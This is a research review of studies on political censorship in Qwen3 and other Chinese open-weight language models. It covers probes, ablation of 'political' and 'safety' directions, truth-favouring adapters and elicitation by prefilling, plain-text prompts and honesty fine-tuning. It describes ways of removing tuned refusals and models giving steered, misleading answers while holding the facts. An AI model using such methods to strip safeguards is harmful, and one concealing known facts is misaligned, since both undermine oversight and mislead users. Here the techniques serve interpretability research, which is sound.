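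Earlier alignment tuning may also have indirectly affected Qwen3's base models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes pretraining on about 36 trillion tokens. Alibaba used models from the previous generation, Qwen2.5, to write trillions of those tokens as textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code, and to clean up text extracted from PDF documents. If those Qwen2.5 models had already gone through alignment tuning, Qwen3 could have learned some of their political behavior in pretraining.

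Alibaba also labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for qualities such as educational value, subject and safety, and used the labels to filter and mix the data. The report does not describe any political filtering, but filtering for safety could remove text about massacres or unrest. Qwen3's base models are therefore an imperfect guide to what a model trained on unfiltered data would know.

To isolate the effect of tuning, Sanchez would have to run the 31 comparisons on the base and tuned versions of the same model. The eight neutral facts that the base model passed would be the most informative. If the tuned version ranked falsehoods above those truths, tuning would be the likely cause. If it passed them too, tuning must affect its answers in some other way, perhaps by teaching it to refuse questions without changing how it ranks sentences.

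Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compared the hidden states of the base and tuned versions of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained the base version to reproduce the tuned version's hidden states on ordinary user prompts, which removed most of the general differences between the two. They then gave both models 518 groups of ten prompts and measured how far apart their hidden states still were.

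Of the 518 groups, the one about politically sensitive Chinese topics had the largest difference, more than four standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. When Haselhorst and colleagues repeated the procedure with the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2, the same group's difference was below that average. Qwen's tuning evidently changed how the model processes these subjects in a way that Llama's did not.

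The signal was much weaker than in models with deliberately planted hidden behaviours, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not conclude that Alibaba installed it on purpose. A difference in hidden states also can't show whether the tuned model gives true sentences a lower probability, because a model that had only learned to refuse questions about Tiananmen might have the same difference.

### Training an adapter to favour the truth

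Sanchez's second experiment asks whether a small correction can reverse the rankings. The adapter works on the final hidden state, just before the model's output layer. Qwen3's own weights stay frozen throughout. Training proceeds in these steps:

1. The frozen model reads a true sentence and its false rivals and produces a final hidden state for each token.
2. The adapter computes a correction from each hidden state and adds it.
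3. The output layer turns the corrected states into token probabilities, which give a new margin for the fact.
4. A loss function measures how far the margin falls short of a target, and the training algorithm adjusts only the adapter's weights to reduce the shortfall.

The adapter has 786,432 weights, about one for every 10,000 in Qwen3-8B. Three 4,096-by-64 matrices have the same number of weights. An adapter of this shape compresses the 4,096 entries of a hidden state into two sets of 64 values, uses one set to strengthen or weaken the other, and expands the result back to 4,096 entries. Sanchez also tried a simpler version without this gating step, and neither version consistently did better.

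Training uses a *hinge loss*, max(0, target − margin). With a target of 1, the Tiananmen fact with a margin of −17.56 would add 18.56 to the loss, while the one with a margin of +17.96 would add nothing. Training therefore concentrates on facts that the model still ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by less than the target.

An adapter could reduce this loss by distorting the model's predictions on every subject. To prevent that, Sanchez added anchor facts, for which the model already preferred the true sentence and should continue to do so. The model did not switch to preferring the false sentence for any of them.

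Earlier attempts at the experiment had failed because the code called MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, in a way that returned zero for every weight adjustment without an error message. The adapter had never trained, so those failures provided no evidence about Qwen3.

With the fault corrected, Sanchez trained adapters for the base versions of Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B. Each run trained on 15 of the 31 facts and tested on the other 16, with five random divisions of the facts for each model size. The adapters learned all 15 training facts. On the test facts, they ranked the truth first in 11 to 39 percent of cases, or about two to six of the 16.

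### Memorised facts and held-out facts

The perfect score on the training facts is weak evidence of what Qwen3 knew. Sanchez labeled the true sentences for the adapter, which had more than 50,000 weights per fact. It could have learned 15 falsehoods the same way if the labels had been swapped. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* uses this ability of small adapters to teach models new facts, although its adapters change the network's inner layers rather than only its final output.

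The held-out facts are more relevant because the adapter was not trained on their labels. If it ranks a new fact correctly, the information might come from Qwen3's hidden states, but the adapter could also have learned only to favor certain words. The false sentences follow official narratives and the true ones contradict them, so an adapter with no information about the events could get some new facts right by making words such as "killed" more probable and words such as "harmony" less probable.

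False sentences that criticise the government would expose such a shortcut. An adapter that had found a signal for truth should rank "Soldiers shot protesters in Beijing in 1989" above the same sentence with the year changed to 1979, while one that had learned to favour harsh language should not favour either version.

The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the figures for the unmodified model are inconsistent. Sanchez gives a baseline of 6.5 percent for the held-out facts, which would make 11 to 39 percent a clear improvement. But by the same method, the base version of Qwen3-8B passed 45 percent of all 31 facts. If the 16 held-out facts were chosen at random, about seven should have passed, but the stated baseline implies only one. If 45 percent is the right comparison for the 8B model, even 39 percent would be a decline, though still above the 25 percent expected from random ranking.

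The 6.5 percent figure matches two facts out of 31, so it may describe the whole set under a different scoring rule or set-up.

One possible difference is in the output layer. A language model uses an input matrix to turn each token into a vector and an output matrix to turn the final hidden state into token scores. In models with tied embeddings, a single matrix does both. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists tied embeddings for the 4B model and separate matrices for the 8B and 14B models. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) lists the same for the base versions.

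If the adapter code used the input matrix where it needed the output matrix, the 8B and 14B models would produce nearly meaningless token scores. Every token might then be about equally improbable, and the shortest sentence would usually get the highest probability. If the true sentences tended to be longer than their highest-scoring rivals, they could pass less often than chance, which would be consistent with the 6.5 percent baseline. The adapter's gains would then come partly from repairing a faulty calculation.

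The two matrices are the same in the 4B model, so the mistake would change nothing there and a low baseline would need another cause. The simplest check is to score the unmodified models twice, once with their ordinary output layer and once with the adapter code while the adapter adds nothing. The two sets of margins should be identical. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the held-out results are weak evidence that Qwen3 retained the facts.

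### Text from the tuned 14B model

Sanchez also applied adapters to tuned models, and they again corrected the probability rankings. In a small test, the tuned 14B model generated text with an adapter in place. The output was incoherent when the adapter corrected the hidden states at every token position, but coherent and less censored when it corrected only the position from which the model predicts the next token. An adapter that altered the token scores instead of the hidden states produced incoherent text in both set-ups.

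The difference between the first two results is puzzling. An adapter placed after the last layer can't affect how the model processes other tokens, and the next token depends only on the hidden state at the current position. So if the adapter treats each position separately, correcting earlier positions shouldn't change the text. The two set-ups may have differed in some other way, for example because of a bug in the code.

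Even coherent and accurate answers would need careful interpretation, because the adapter's training supplied some of the facts. Better evidence would be correct details that are not in the training sentences and that the same model omits without the adapter, such as the date of the martial law order.

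## Nine open-weight models: reading and removing a political signal

Sanchez's claim that Qwen3's hidden states retain political facts relies partly on work by Frank, who probed nine open-weight models for a political signal. Four are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The others are two GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu, a DeepSeek-R1 model, MiniCPM4.1 from the Chinese group OpenBMB and, for comparison, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The DeepSeek model's hidden states have 3,584 entries, half as many as the full R1's, so it is probably a small distilled version built on Qwen2.5.

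Frank trained probes to recognise sensitive subjects, then removed the signal from the hidden states of four models and examined their answers.

### Why 100 percent accuracy means nothing here

The probes were trained on 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 matched controls. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, gives examples from a later set of 120 pairs. One pair matches a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 with one about the Berlin Wall in the same year. Another matches the question of whether Xi Jinping is a dictator with the same question about Vladimir Putin.

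Frank used ridge probes. A ridge probe looks for weights w that bring the weighted sum w·h close to +1 when the hidden state h comes from a sensitive prompt and close to −1 when it comes from a control. A penalty λ keeps the weights small:

minimise Σ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is the label of prompt i, either +1 or −1. The probes classified all their training prompts correctly at every layer. But probes that separated food prompts from technology prompts also scored 100 percent, and so did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels.

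The reason is geometric. If three dots on paper are not all in one line and each is coloured red or blue, a straight line can always separate the colours. With four dots this can fail, for example when opposite corners of a square share a colour. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any labelling of d + 1 points, apart from special arrangements such as dots in a line. Qwen3-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the limit is 4,097 points, and Frank had 48. A suitable boundary therefore exists for practically every one of the about 281 trillion ways to label 48 prompts as sensitive or not.

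### Holding out a whole topic

A more informative test leaves out all prompts on one topic during training and then runs the probe on them. A probe trained without Tiananmen prompts can recognise them only if they share something with prompts on the other sensitive topics.

The political probes scored 93.8 to 100 percent on held-out topics, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50 percent. The low end of the range is uncertain because Frank gives it as 87.5 percent elsewhere in the same study and as 91 percent in the follow-up, but all three figures are far above chance. The signal emerged at about layer 3 and was well established by layer 12.

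Because these probes detect topic rather than truth, a model that had learned only the official account of 1989 could pass the same test. The probes therefore do not support Sanchez's claim that the hidden states retain the facts.

The probes may be detecting China as a topic rather than political sensitivity. In the examples above, the sensitive prompts are about China and the controls are about other countries, so a probe that had learned to detect China would also do well on a held-out Chinese topic. Controls about uncontroversial Chinese subjects, such as high-speed trains, would help separate the two.

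In an exploratory set of 17 prompts in the follow-up, prompts with the same politically significant keyword scored +6.2 along Qwen3-8B's political direction when they were about tourism and up to +8.2 when they were openly political. This is some evidence that the signal depends on context as well as the keyword, though a harmless question about a sensitive place still produces much of it.

### The older debate over probe baselines

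Researchers have argued about such baselines since *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which examined whether a successful probe reads a property from a model or learns the task itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they invented a control task in which each word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could succeed at this only by memorising each word's tag.

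A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores *selectivity*. The linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points and the network's was 4.5, so the network's accuracy, though slightly higher, was weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Love* can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag in every sentence. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this doesn't resemble natural language and that the best strategy for the task is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the hidden states, instead of accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still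 presents selectivity as a check on high probe accuracy.

By this measure, the political probes have zero selectivity on their training prompts, because probes trained on shuffled labels also scored 100 percent. On held-out topics, their selectivity is at least about 44 points, based on the 93.8 percent figure.

Shuffling the labels does not test whether the signal depends on the model's training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that classified the sentiment of film reviews from the hidden states of BERT, an older language model, with better than chance accuracy on sentences the probe had not been trained on. That BERT had random weights and had learned nothing, but its hidden states still carried traces of the words in each sentence. A probe on a randomised Qwen3 might identify many political prompts in the same way, from words such as "government" that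 appear across topics. Comparing the trained model with a randomised copy would show how much of the signal depends on training.

### Subtracting the signal

To test whether the signal affects the answers, Frank used ablation. The first step is to compute a direction from the average hidden states of the two groups of prompts:

v = (average sensitive state − average control state), scaled to length 1

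The second step changes each hidden state h:

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

The number α sets the strength, and α = 1 removes exactly the component along v. Frank used strengths from 2 to 20, which reverse the component and enlarge it. An invented hidden state with only two entries, (3, 4), illustrates the effect when v points along the first entry.

| Strength α | Altered state | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | (3, 4) | 5.0 |
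| 1 | (0, 4) | 4.0 |
| 2 | (−3, 4) | 5.0 |
| 5 | (−12, 4) | 12.6 |
| 20 | (−57, 4) | 57.1 |

Frank also tried to protect unrelated abilities. He ran eight prompts through the model for each of mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety, and computed two directions per ability from the hidden states. He made these ten directions the columns of a matrix A and computed the cleaned direction as v − A(AᵀA + 0.01·I)⁻¹Aᵀv, which removes most of the overlap between v and the protected abilities. A further step removed the rest, reducing the overlap from about 7 percent to nearly zero overall. In the DeepSeek model, however, the cleaned and uncleaned directions gave identical refusal rates. The cleaning also did not protect historical facts, because historical knowledge was not among the protected abilities.

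### How many refusals there were to remove

According to Frank, ablating the political direction eliminated refusals in every model. As a check, Frank also ablated directions for sentiment and formality, plus a random direction, each at six layers. The numbers of prompts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Prompts | Refusals before ablation | Largest change from a control direction |
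|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | 6 | 3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 48 | 5 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48 | 2 | 2 |

Only Qwen3-8B refused often enough for a clear result. In Phi-4-mini, ablating a sentiment direction at one layer raised refusals from three to seven, a larger change than eliminating all three original refusals. Frank describes this as a change in a single prompt, but refusals rose by four.

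The random direction is also a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a hidden state's projection onto a random direction is typically only about one sixty-fourth of the state's length, so subtracting two or even five times that projection changes the state very little. A stricter control would move the state in a random direction by the same distance as the political ablation did.

Even in Qwen3-8B, the result depended on which prompts were used to compute the direction. Removing a direction computed from Tiananmen prompts alone reduced refusals of Tiananmen questions from about 100 percent to zero. Removing one computed from eight topics reduced refusals on the 72 prompts only from 23.6 to about 18.4 percent.

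The first Tiananmen experiment was flawed because four of the eight prompts used to choose the ablation strength were also in the test. Frank repeated it with separate prompts and reports that this resolves the problem. But the repeat can't confirm the original effect, because there were no refusals to remove. Without any ablation, the model already answered both new Tiananmen test prompts and all eight prompts from a broader set.

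### From 15 accurate answers to 17

Ending refusals would matter more if the models then answered accurately. Frank had people classify 96 answers pooled from several models, 32 from each of three conditions: no ablation, ablation of the political direction, and ablation of a direction for refusing harmful requests.

| Answers (of 32) | No ablation | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
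|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive in line with the official position | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Confabulated (made up) | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Frank concludes from this panel that removing the political direction removes the censorship and lets GLM, DeepSeek and Phi answer correctly. But accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32 (46.9 to 53.1 percent), and evasive answers fell by only two. Two sets of 32 answers with the same 50 percent chance of being accurate would differ by two or more about 70 percent of the time.

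Removing the safety direction worked about as well as removing the political direction. It produced 25 answers that were accurate or partly factual, compared with 24 for the political direction and 20 with no ablation. If the political direction specifically controlled censorship, removing it should have worked clearly better.

The ablation could have damaged factual answers, but across the panel it left them mostly intact. However, nearly half the answers were already accurate before the ablation, so there was little censorship to remove. The direction was also less certain in GLM-4 and Phi-4 than in Qwen3-8B. When Frank recomputed it from random resamples of the prompts, the cosine between the new and original directions, where 1 means identical, was above 0.95 in Qwen3-8B, but 0.55 to 0.80 in GLM-4 and 0.58 to 0.83 in Phi-4.

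### Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen

Ablation had its strongest effect in Qwen3-8B, where the altered model gave almost no accurate answers. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao briefly invited criticism of the Communist Party in the 1950s. Frank classified 96 answers after political ablation, at several strengths, and 48 after safety ablation.

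| Answer | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Generic text that lost the topic | 14% | 2% |
| Garbled | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
| Evasion | 1% | 23% |
| Partly factual | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

Frank reports that 72 percent of answers are confabulated and describes them as containing wrong events or dates. Those two categories add up to only 59 percent, and the rest is generic text.

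Frank's explanation is that Qwen3-8B entangles its political signal with the facts. The direction that marks a question about Tiananmen as sensitive would also carry the information that the event took place in China in 1989 and involved student protests, so removing the signal would remove those facts too. GLM, DeepSeek and Phi would store the signal and the facts separately. The wrong events fit this account, since the model still describes a well-known violent event, but the wrong one. The account would also explain why removing the safety direction produced no wrong events.

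The entanglement may, however, come from how the direction was estimated rather than from the model. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use features that merely correlate with its target, even when the target's own features would allow perfect accuracy. Removing what the probe found can then destroy useful information, in the worst case leaving a classifier that guesses at random. Frank's direction comes from a difference of averages, but it has the same weakness. If the sensitive prompts are about China and the controls are not, the difference also reflects the topic of China. Reversing the direction could then push the model from Tiananmen towards violent events elsewhere, such as Pearl Harbor.

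A third possibility is that the ablation was strong enough to damage the model. The follow-up reports average scores along a political direction at layer 35 of Qwen3-8B of 142.3 for sensitive prompts and 110.5 for controls. Removing the whole component would move the average sensitive prompt from 142.3 to zero, more than four times as far as moving it to the control average. Ablating at α = 2 would move it to −142.3. Frank ablated earlier layers, but if the scores there are similar, the ablation produced hidden states unlike any the model normally computes.

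Other experiments make damage plausible. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) altered internal features of two Llama models to give their answers a certain style, such as humorous or empathetic, then tested them on 171 multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. The 8-billion-weight model answered 66 percent correctly when the prompt simply requested the style, but only 46 percent when its features were altered. For the 70-billion-weight model, accuracy was 87 percent with prompting and 73 percent with altered features. Altering features also made answers much less coherent, especially in the smaller model.

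Stronger interventions tend to do more harm. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence and relevance fell steadily as intervention strength increased and approached zero at the highest settings. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this decline as hidden states leaving the region the model normally uses, so later layers no longer process them reliably. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that practitioners mostly choose the strength by trial and error.

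In Qwen3-8B, 19 percent of the answers after political ablation were garbled, so some damage is certain. The comparison with safety ablation can't show how much of the rest was also due to damage, because a political question probably has a much larger component along the political direction than along the safety direction, and the same α would therefore disturb it more.

The follow-up provides some evidence that the facts do not disappear with the signal. Frank subtracted a fixed amount along the political direction, instead of a multiple of what each hidden state contained, and gradually increased it. Qwen3-8B at first refused all eight Tiananmen prompts. As the amount grew, it gave evasive answers and then answers that three AI judges labelled factual. If those labels are right, the model can lose much of the political signal and still describe what happened in 1989.

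People still need to check the labels. The judges chose among six categories, none of which covered a confident account of the wrong event, so they might have labeled such an answer factual. Human raters checked only whether answers were refusals.

A direct test would set the component to its average value for control prompts and ask about uncensored Chinese history as well as Tiananmen. If the model then named the wrong dynasty or emperor, the direction would carry general information about China. If it answered the history questions correctly but still described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, Frank's explanation would look much stronger. Either way, the confabulated answers don't show that tuning removed the facts, because the model may have had them before the ablation disrupted it.

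### Answers in English, refusals in Chinese

The best evidence of masking in Frank's study comes from comparing one model's answers in two languages, without changing its hidden states. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 gave detailed, historically accurate answers to all 32 sensitive prompts in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The weights were the same in both languages, so the model held facts that it declined to give in Chinese.

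Frank reports few refusals, giving the count once as 3 of 16 Chinese prompts (18.8 percent) and once as 4 of 16. A model can also learn a fact in one language and fail to recall it in another, but that would more likely produce wrong or vague answers than refusals on a few sensitive subjects.

The models' answers to Chinese prompts also varied widely. Human reviewers classified 32 answers from each of four models and could assign an answer to more than one category.

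| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refusal | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

GLM-4-9B's result shows that a Chinese company can release a model that answers most such questions accurately in Chinese. DeepSeek's size suggests that it is a retrained Qwen2.5, which may explain why the two models are similar.

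Phi-4-mini refused only provocative prompts, such as one calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator, whereas the Chinese models also refused plain factual questions about Tiananmen. Frank interprets Phi-4-mini's refusals as a general safety response and the Chinese models' refusals as political censorship. This distinction is useful, but it mostly concerns a few subjects. In the follow-up's 120 English prompts, Qwen3-8B consistently refused only those about Tiananmen. It refused one of eight on Falun Gong, the banned spiritual movement, and none on the other 13 subjects.

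### Refusals give way to steered answers

Across four Qwen models, refusals first rose and then disappeared, while answers moved closer to the official line. Google's Gemini model rated the non-refusals from 1 (neutral) to 5 (fully steered).

| Model | Release | Refusals of 16 Chinese prompts | Average steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
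| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

A test that counted only refusals would rate the Qwen3.5 models as uncensored. On similar questions about Western events, the models scored about 1. For example, they wrote neutrally about the 1970 Kent State University shootings, in which soldiers killed four students at a protest in Ohio. A separate set of 24 prompts in the follow-up showed the same pattern. Qwen2.5 refused 4 percent of them, Qwen3 refused 33 percent, and both Qwen3.5 models refused none.

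The perfect score of 5.00 is uncertain because no human has validated it, and AI judges differed from a human rater when classifying answers. When Gemini and the human classified the same 96 ablated answers, Gemini marked 43 as evasive in line with the official position, and the human agreed on only 14. The human judged most of the other 29 to be partly factual, and some to be fully accurate. Claude Haiku, another AI judge, also marked about twice as many answers as evasive as the human did. Frank therefore treats the steering scores as rankings rather than exact measurements. Two of the Qwen3.5-9B answers were short scripted replies that Gemini rated as close to refusals.

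Steered answers do still occur. Human reviewers found propaganda in 94 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers, but those answers don't show whether the model also encodes a different account.

### The 46-model screen

Frank also tested 46 models from 28 companies and research groups through an online service, comparing how often each model censored its answers about China and about similar subjects elsewhere. In the first round, which used eight prompts of each kind, 14 models showed large differences, but most of those differences disappeared with 32 prompts of each kind.

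| Model | Difference with 8 prompts | Difference with 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi-K2 | +88 points | +9 points |
| DeepSeek v3-0324 | +75 points | −3 points |
| MiniMax | +61 points | 0 points |
| Baidu Ernie | −50 points | +74 points |

A positive number means more censorship of the Chinese subjects. Of the 38 models that returned usable data, only four had a difference above 20 points. They were Ernie and Qwen3-8B at +74, Amazon's Nova at +38 and a model by the Chinese company Meituan at +21. Another 29 were within 10 points of zero, including every leading Western model in the test.

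Frank attributes the early results to noise, because one changed answer out of eight moves the score by 12.5 points. But chance can hardly explain a fall from +88 to +9. If the first eight prompts were among the 32 and Kimi-K2 still censored seven of them, those seven would make up 22 percent of all the answers. The original prompts were probably unrepresentative, or something in the test or the online service changed between rounds.

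### Detect, route, output

Frank summarises the findings in a three-stage framework. The model first detects a sensitive subject, then *routes* it by selecting a response such as refusing or steering, and finally writes the output. On this view, the models detect sensitive subjects in much the same way, and their differences come from the routing each company's tuning has taught them.

Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, is Frank's example of detection without routing. Probes recognised political prompts in its hidden states, but the model refused none of them in English and only 6.2 percent in Chinese. The follow-up shows that the strength of the signal doesn't determine whether a model refuses either. Qwen3-8B answered one prompt that scored 8.19 along the political direction and refused another that scored 7.76.

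Frank then looked for the components that do the routing. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads, which pass information between tokens. Frank swapped the output of individual heads between a sensitive prompt and its control, and measured how much this closed the gap between the model's responses. The strongest candidate trigger closed it by 1.1 percent, though disabling that head weakened the contribution of five of six later heads. In Phi-4-mini, which Frank tested on harmful requests, disabling one head left 32 of 33 refusals in place, while disabling ten heads across several layers left only eight of them. Routing therefore seems to be spread over many parts of the network.

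Frank also argues that routing differs between companies, partly because a direction from one model did not work in another. Applying Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4-9B only reduced refusals from five to four of 48, and its cosine with GLM's own direction was 0.004. This is weak evidence, because a direction copied between models can fail even if both models work the same way. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved that two models with identical outputs can have final hidden states in different coordinates. They transferred probes for unsafe content from a Qwen model to a Mistral model after first aligning the models' coordinates, and the political direction would need the same alignment.

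### Four levels of evidence

Frank proposes that studies state how strong their evidence is for the claim that a model encodes a concept, using four levels.

| Level | Test | Result in Frank's study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A probe separates its training examples | 100 percent, but so do shuffled labels |
| 2 | The probe works on a held-out topic | About 90 percent or more, against 50 for shuffled labels |
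| 3 | Removing the direction changes behaviour | Clear for Tiananmen refusals in Qwen3-8B; few refusals to remove in other models |
| 4 | The errors after removal show what the direction carries | Wrong events in Qwen3-8B, none in the pooled panel |

The second level improves on studies that stop at training accuracy. The fourth is harder to interpret, because errors after an ablation may reflect the damage it caused rather than the information the direction encodes. Repeating the ablation at several strengths, including α = 1, would help distinguish these two causes.

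Frank offers the three stages as a description that fits the results, and notes that no one has observed such a mechanism and that other internal arrangements could produce the same behaviour. Frank concludes that later training adds routing and leaves knowledge in place. But the models in the comparison came from different companies and differed in pretraining as well as tuning, so the comparison doesn't show that tuning alone caused their behaviour.

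A direction could also pass all four levels in a model that has learned only the official version of events, because each level concerns what a prompt is about, not whether an answer is true. Finding out whether Qwen3 has learned the censored facts requires checking its statements one by one, as Casademunt and colleagues did with truth probes and elicitation.

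## Qwen3 and ninety censored questions: recovering the facts

Casademunt and colleagues asked two tuned Qwen3 models 90 questions about censored subjects and compared the answers with more than 1,500 reference facts. The models were Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which also accepts images and writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers tried eight interventions to get the models to state more of the facts. They also tested whether a truth probe, or the models themselves, could detect the false answers.

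### How 960 questions became 90

The questions cover 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, Falun Gong, Xinjiang, Tibet, the Great Leap Forward and COVID. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions for each subject, with two broad and two targeted questions on each of 20 aspects. It was instructed to choose well-known aspects and to phrase most questions indirectly, because models tend to refuse questions that name a sensitive subject outright.

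Qwen3-32B then answered all 960 questions five times. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (false) to 100 (correct), with 50 for a refusal. Casademunt and colleagues kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, taking at most ten per subject. They used ten of these to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test.

Under this scoring rule, a question that Qwen3-32B always refused would average 50, the same as one it answered correctly half the time and falsely the other half. The lowest-scoring questions are therefore the ones it mostly answered falsely. They don't measure how often Qwen3 misleads people about Chinese politics in general, and they provide little information about subjects it always refuses to discuss.

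To get the reference facts, Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, which they considered uncensored on these subjects, answer each question 20 times. GPT-5.2 split the answers into individual claims, and software merged near-duplicates. A claim became a reference fact if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and passed a check by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each question has about 17 reference facts on average. For a question about why the authorities detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008, the facts include that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for political reform, and that it was inspired by a Czechoslovak document, Charter 77.

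### Stated, omitted or contradicted

The models answered each of the 90 questions ten times. For each answer, Gemini marked every reference fact as stated, omitted or contradicted, and scored the whole answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness.

Casademunt and colleagues report two measures of the facts recovered. The first is the share of facts that an average answer states. The second pools the ten answers and counts a fact as recovered if more answers state it than contradict it, and as contradicted if more contradict it than state it. For example, a fact that one answer states and nine omit is recovered, while a fact that two answers state and three contradict counts as contradicted. GPT-4.1-mini itself stated 82 percent of the facts in an average answer and 98 percent over ten answers, so no censored model could be expected to do much better.

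A high share of contradicted facts may reflect a few blanket denials rather than many separate falsehoods. When asked how the authorities treated Liu Xiaobo's relatives and associates after his Nobel Prize, Qwen3-32B once replied that they received no special treatment. Gemini counted 14 contradicted facts in that short answer.

The fact count is also lenient about invented details, penalizing them only if they contradict something on the list. Liu Xiaobo's wife is called Liu Xia, but in sample answers to the same question, altered versions of Qwen3-32B called her Zhang Lili, Wang Jie and Zhao Weigui. The answer that named Zhang Lili also gave Liu Xiaobo the literature prize instead of the peace prize. It still got credit for 11 facts and a penalty for only one, and scored 15 out of 100 overall. A model can therefore get credit for recovering a fact when it has the gist right, for example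 that the police restricted his wife's movements, but the details wrong.

### Correct answers without any intervention

With no intervention, Qwen3-32B recovered 69 percent of the facts over ten answers and contradicted 22 percent. The smaller model recovered 26 percent and contradicted 44 percent. When asked the same question repeatedly, both models sometimes gave the official account and sometimes contradicted it. In another answer about Liu Xiaobo's relatives, which matched ten reference facts, Qwen3-32B wrote that the authorities monitored the family and that friends who spoke out risked their careers.

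Occasional correct answers like this are direct evidence that the model knows the facts. The question does not contain them and the model had no search results to copy from, so they must come from its weights. This evidence requires no assumption about what a direction in the hidden states means.

The main alternative explanation is lucky guessing. A model that knew only that Liu Xiaobo was a dissident could guess that the police watched his family, but it would be very unlikely to guess that a Czechoslovak manifesto inspired his own. Casademunt and colleagues do not separate specific facts from guessable ones, so their percentages probably overstate the model's detailed knowledge. Still, guessing is unlikely to account for more than a thousand facts.

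Mixed answers alone do not prove suppression, since a model that is unsure of a fact, such as a record label, also gives different answers on different attempts. But errors from ordinary uncertainty should not favor one side, and the false answers that Casademunt and colleagues published mostly repeat the government's position. If the model is suppressing facts, changing the conditions under which it answers should also lead it to state more of them.

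### Eight interventions

The table shows the percentage of facts that each model recovered and contradicted over ten answers.

| Intervention | Qwen3-32B recovered | Qwen3-32B contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B recovered | Qwen3-VL-8B contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| Instruction to be truthful | 76.1 | 19.6 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
| Beginning the model's answer for it | 77.4 | 14.7 | 36.7 | 36.2 |
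| Having the model write the user's turn | 53.6 | 21.0 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Plain text outside the chat format | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
| Sixteen earlier truthful answers | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
| Removing a refusal direction | 85.7 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
| Adding an honesty direction | 84.9 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 37.0 |
| Fine-tuning on honesty data | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |

Prompting with plain text worked well on both models. A chat model normally receives a conversation with special markers around each turn, and alignment tuning shapes what it writes after those markers. Without them, the model continues the text as a document, much as it did in pretraining. The prompt also introduced the answer as coming from an unbiased AI, and that framing may explain some of the effect. The models often included official falsehoods as well, but as examples of what a censored system would answer.

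Putting truthful answers earlier in the conversation worked about as well on Qwen3-32B. Casademunt and colleagues used questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with correct answers that the model itself had written. But answers to random chat requests also helped noticeably, so the honesty of the examples was not the main cause. They suggest that the effect of censorship training weakens when a long conversation comes before the question. However, 32 examples worked less well than 16.

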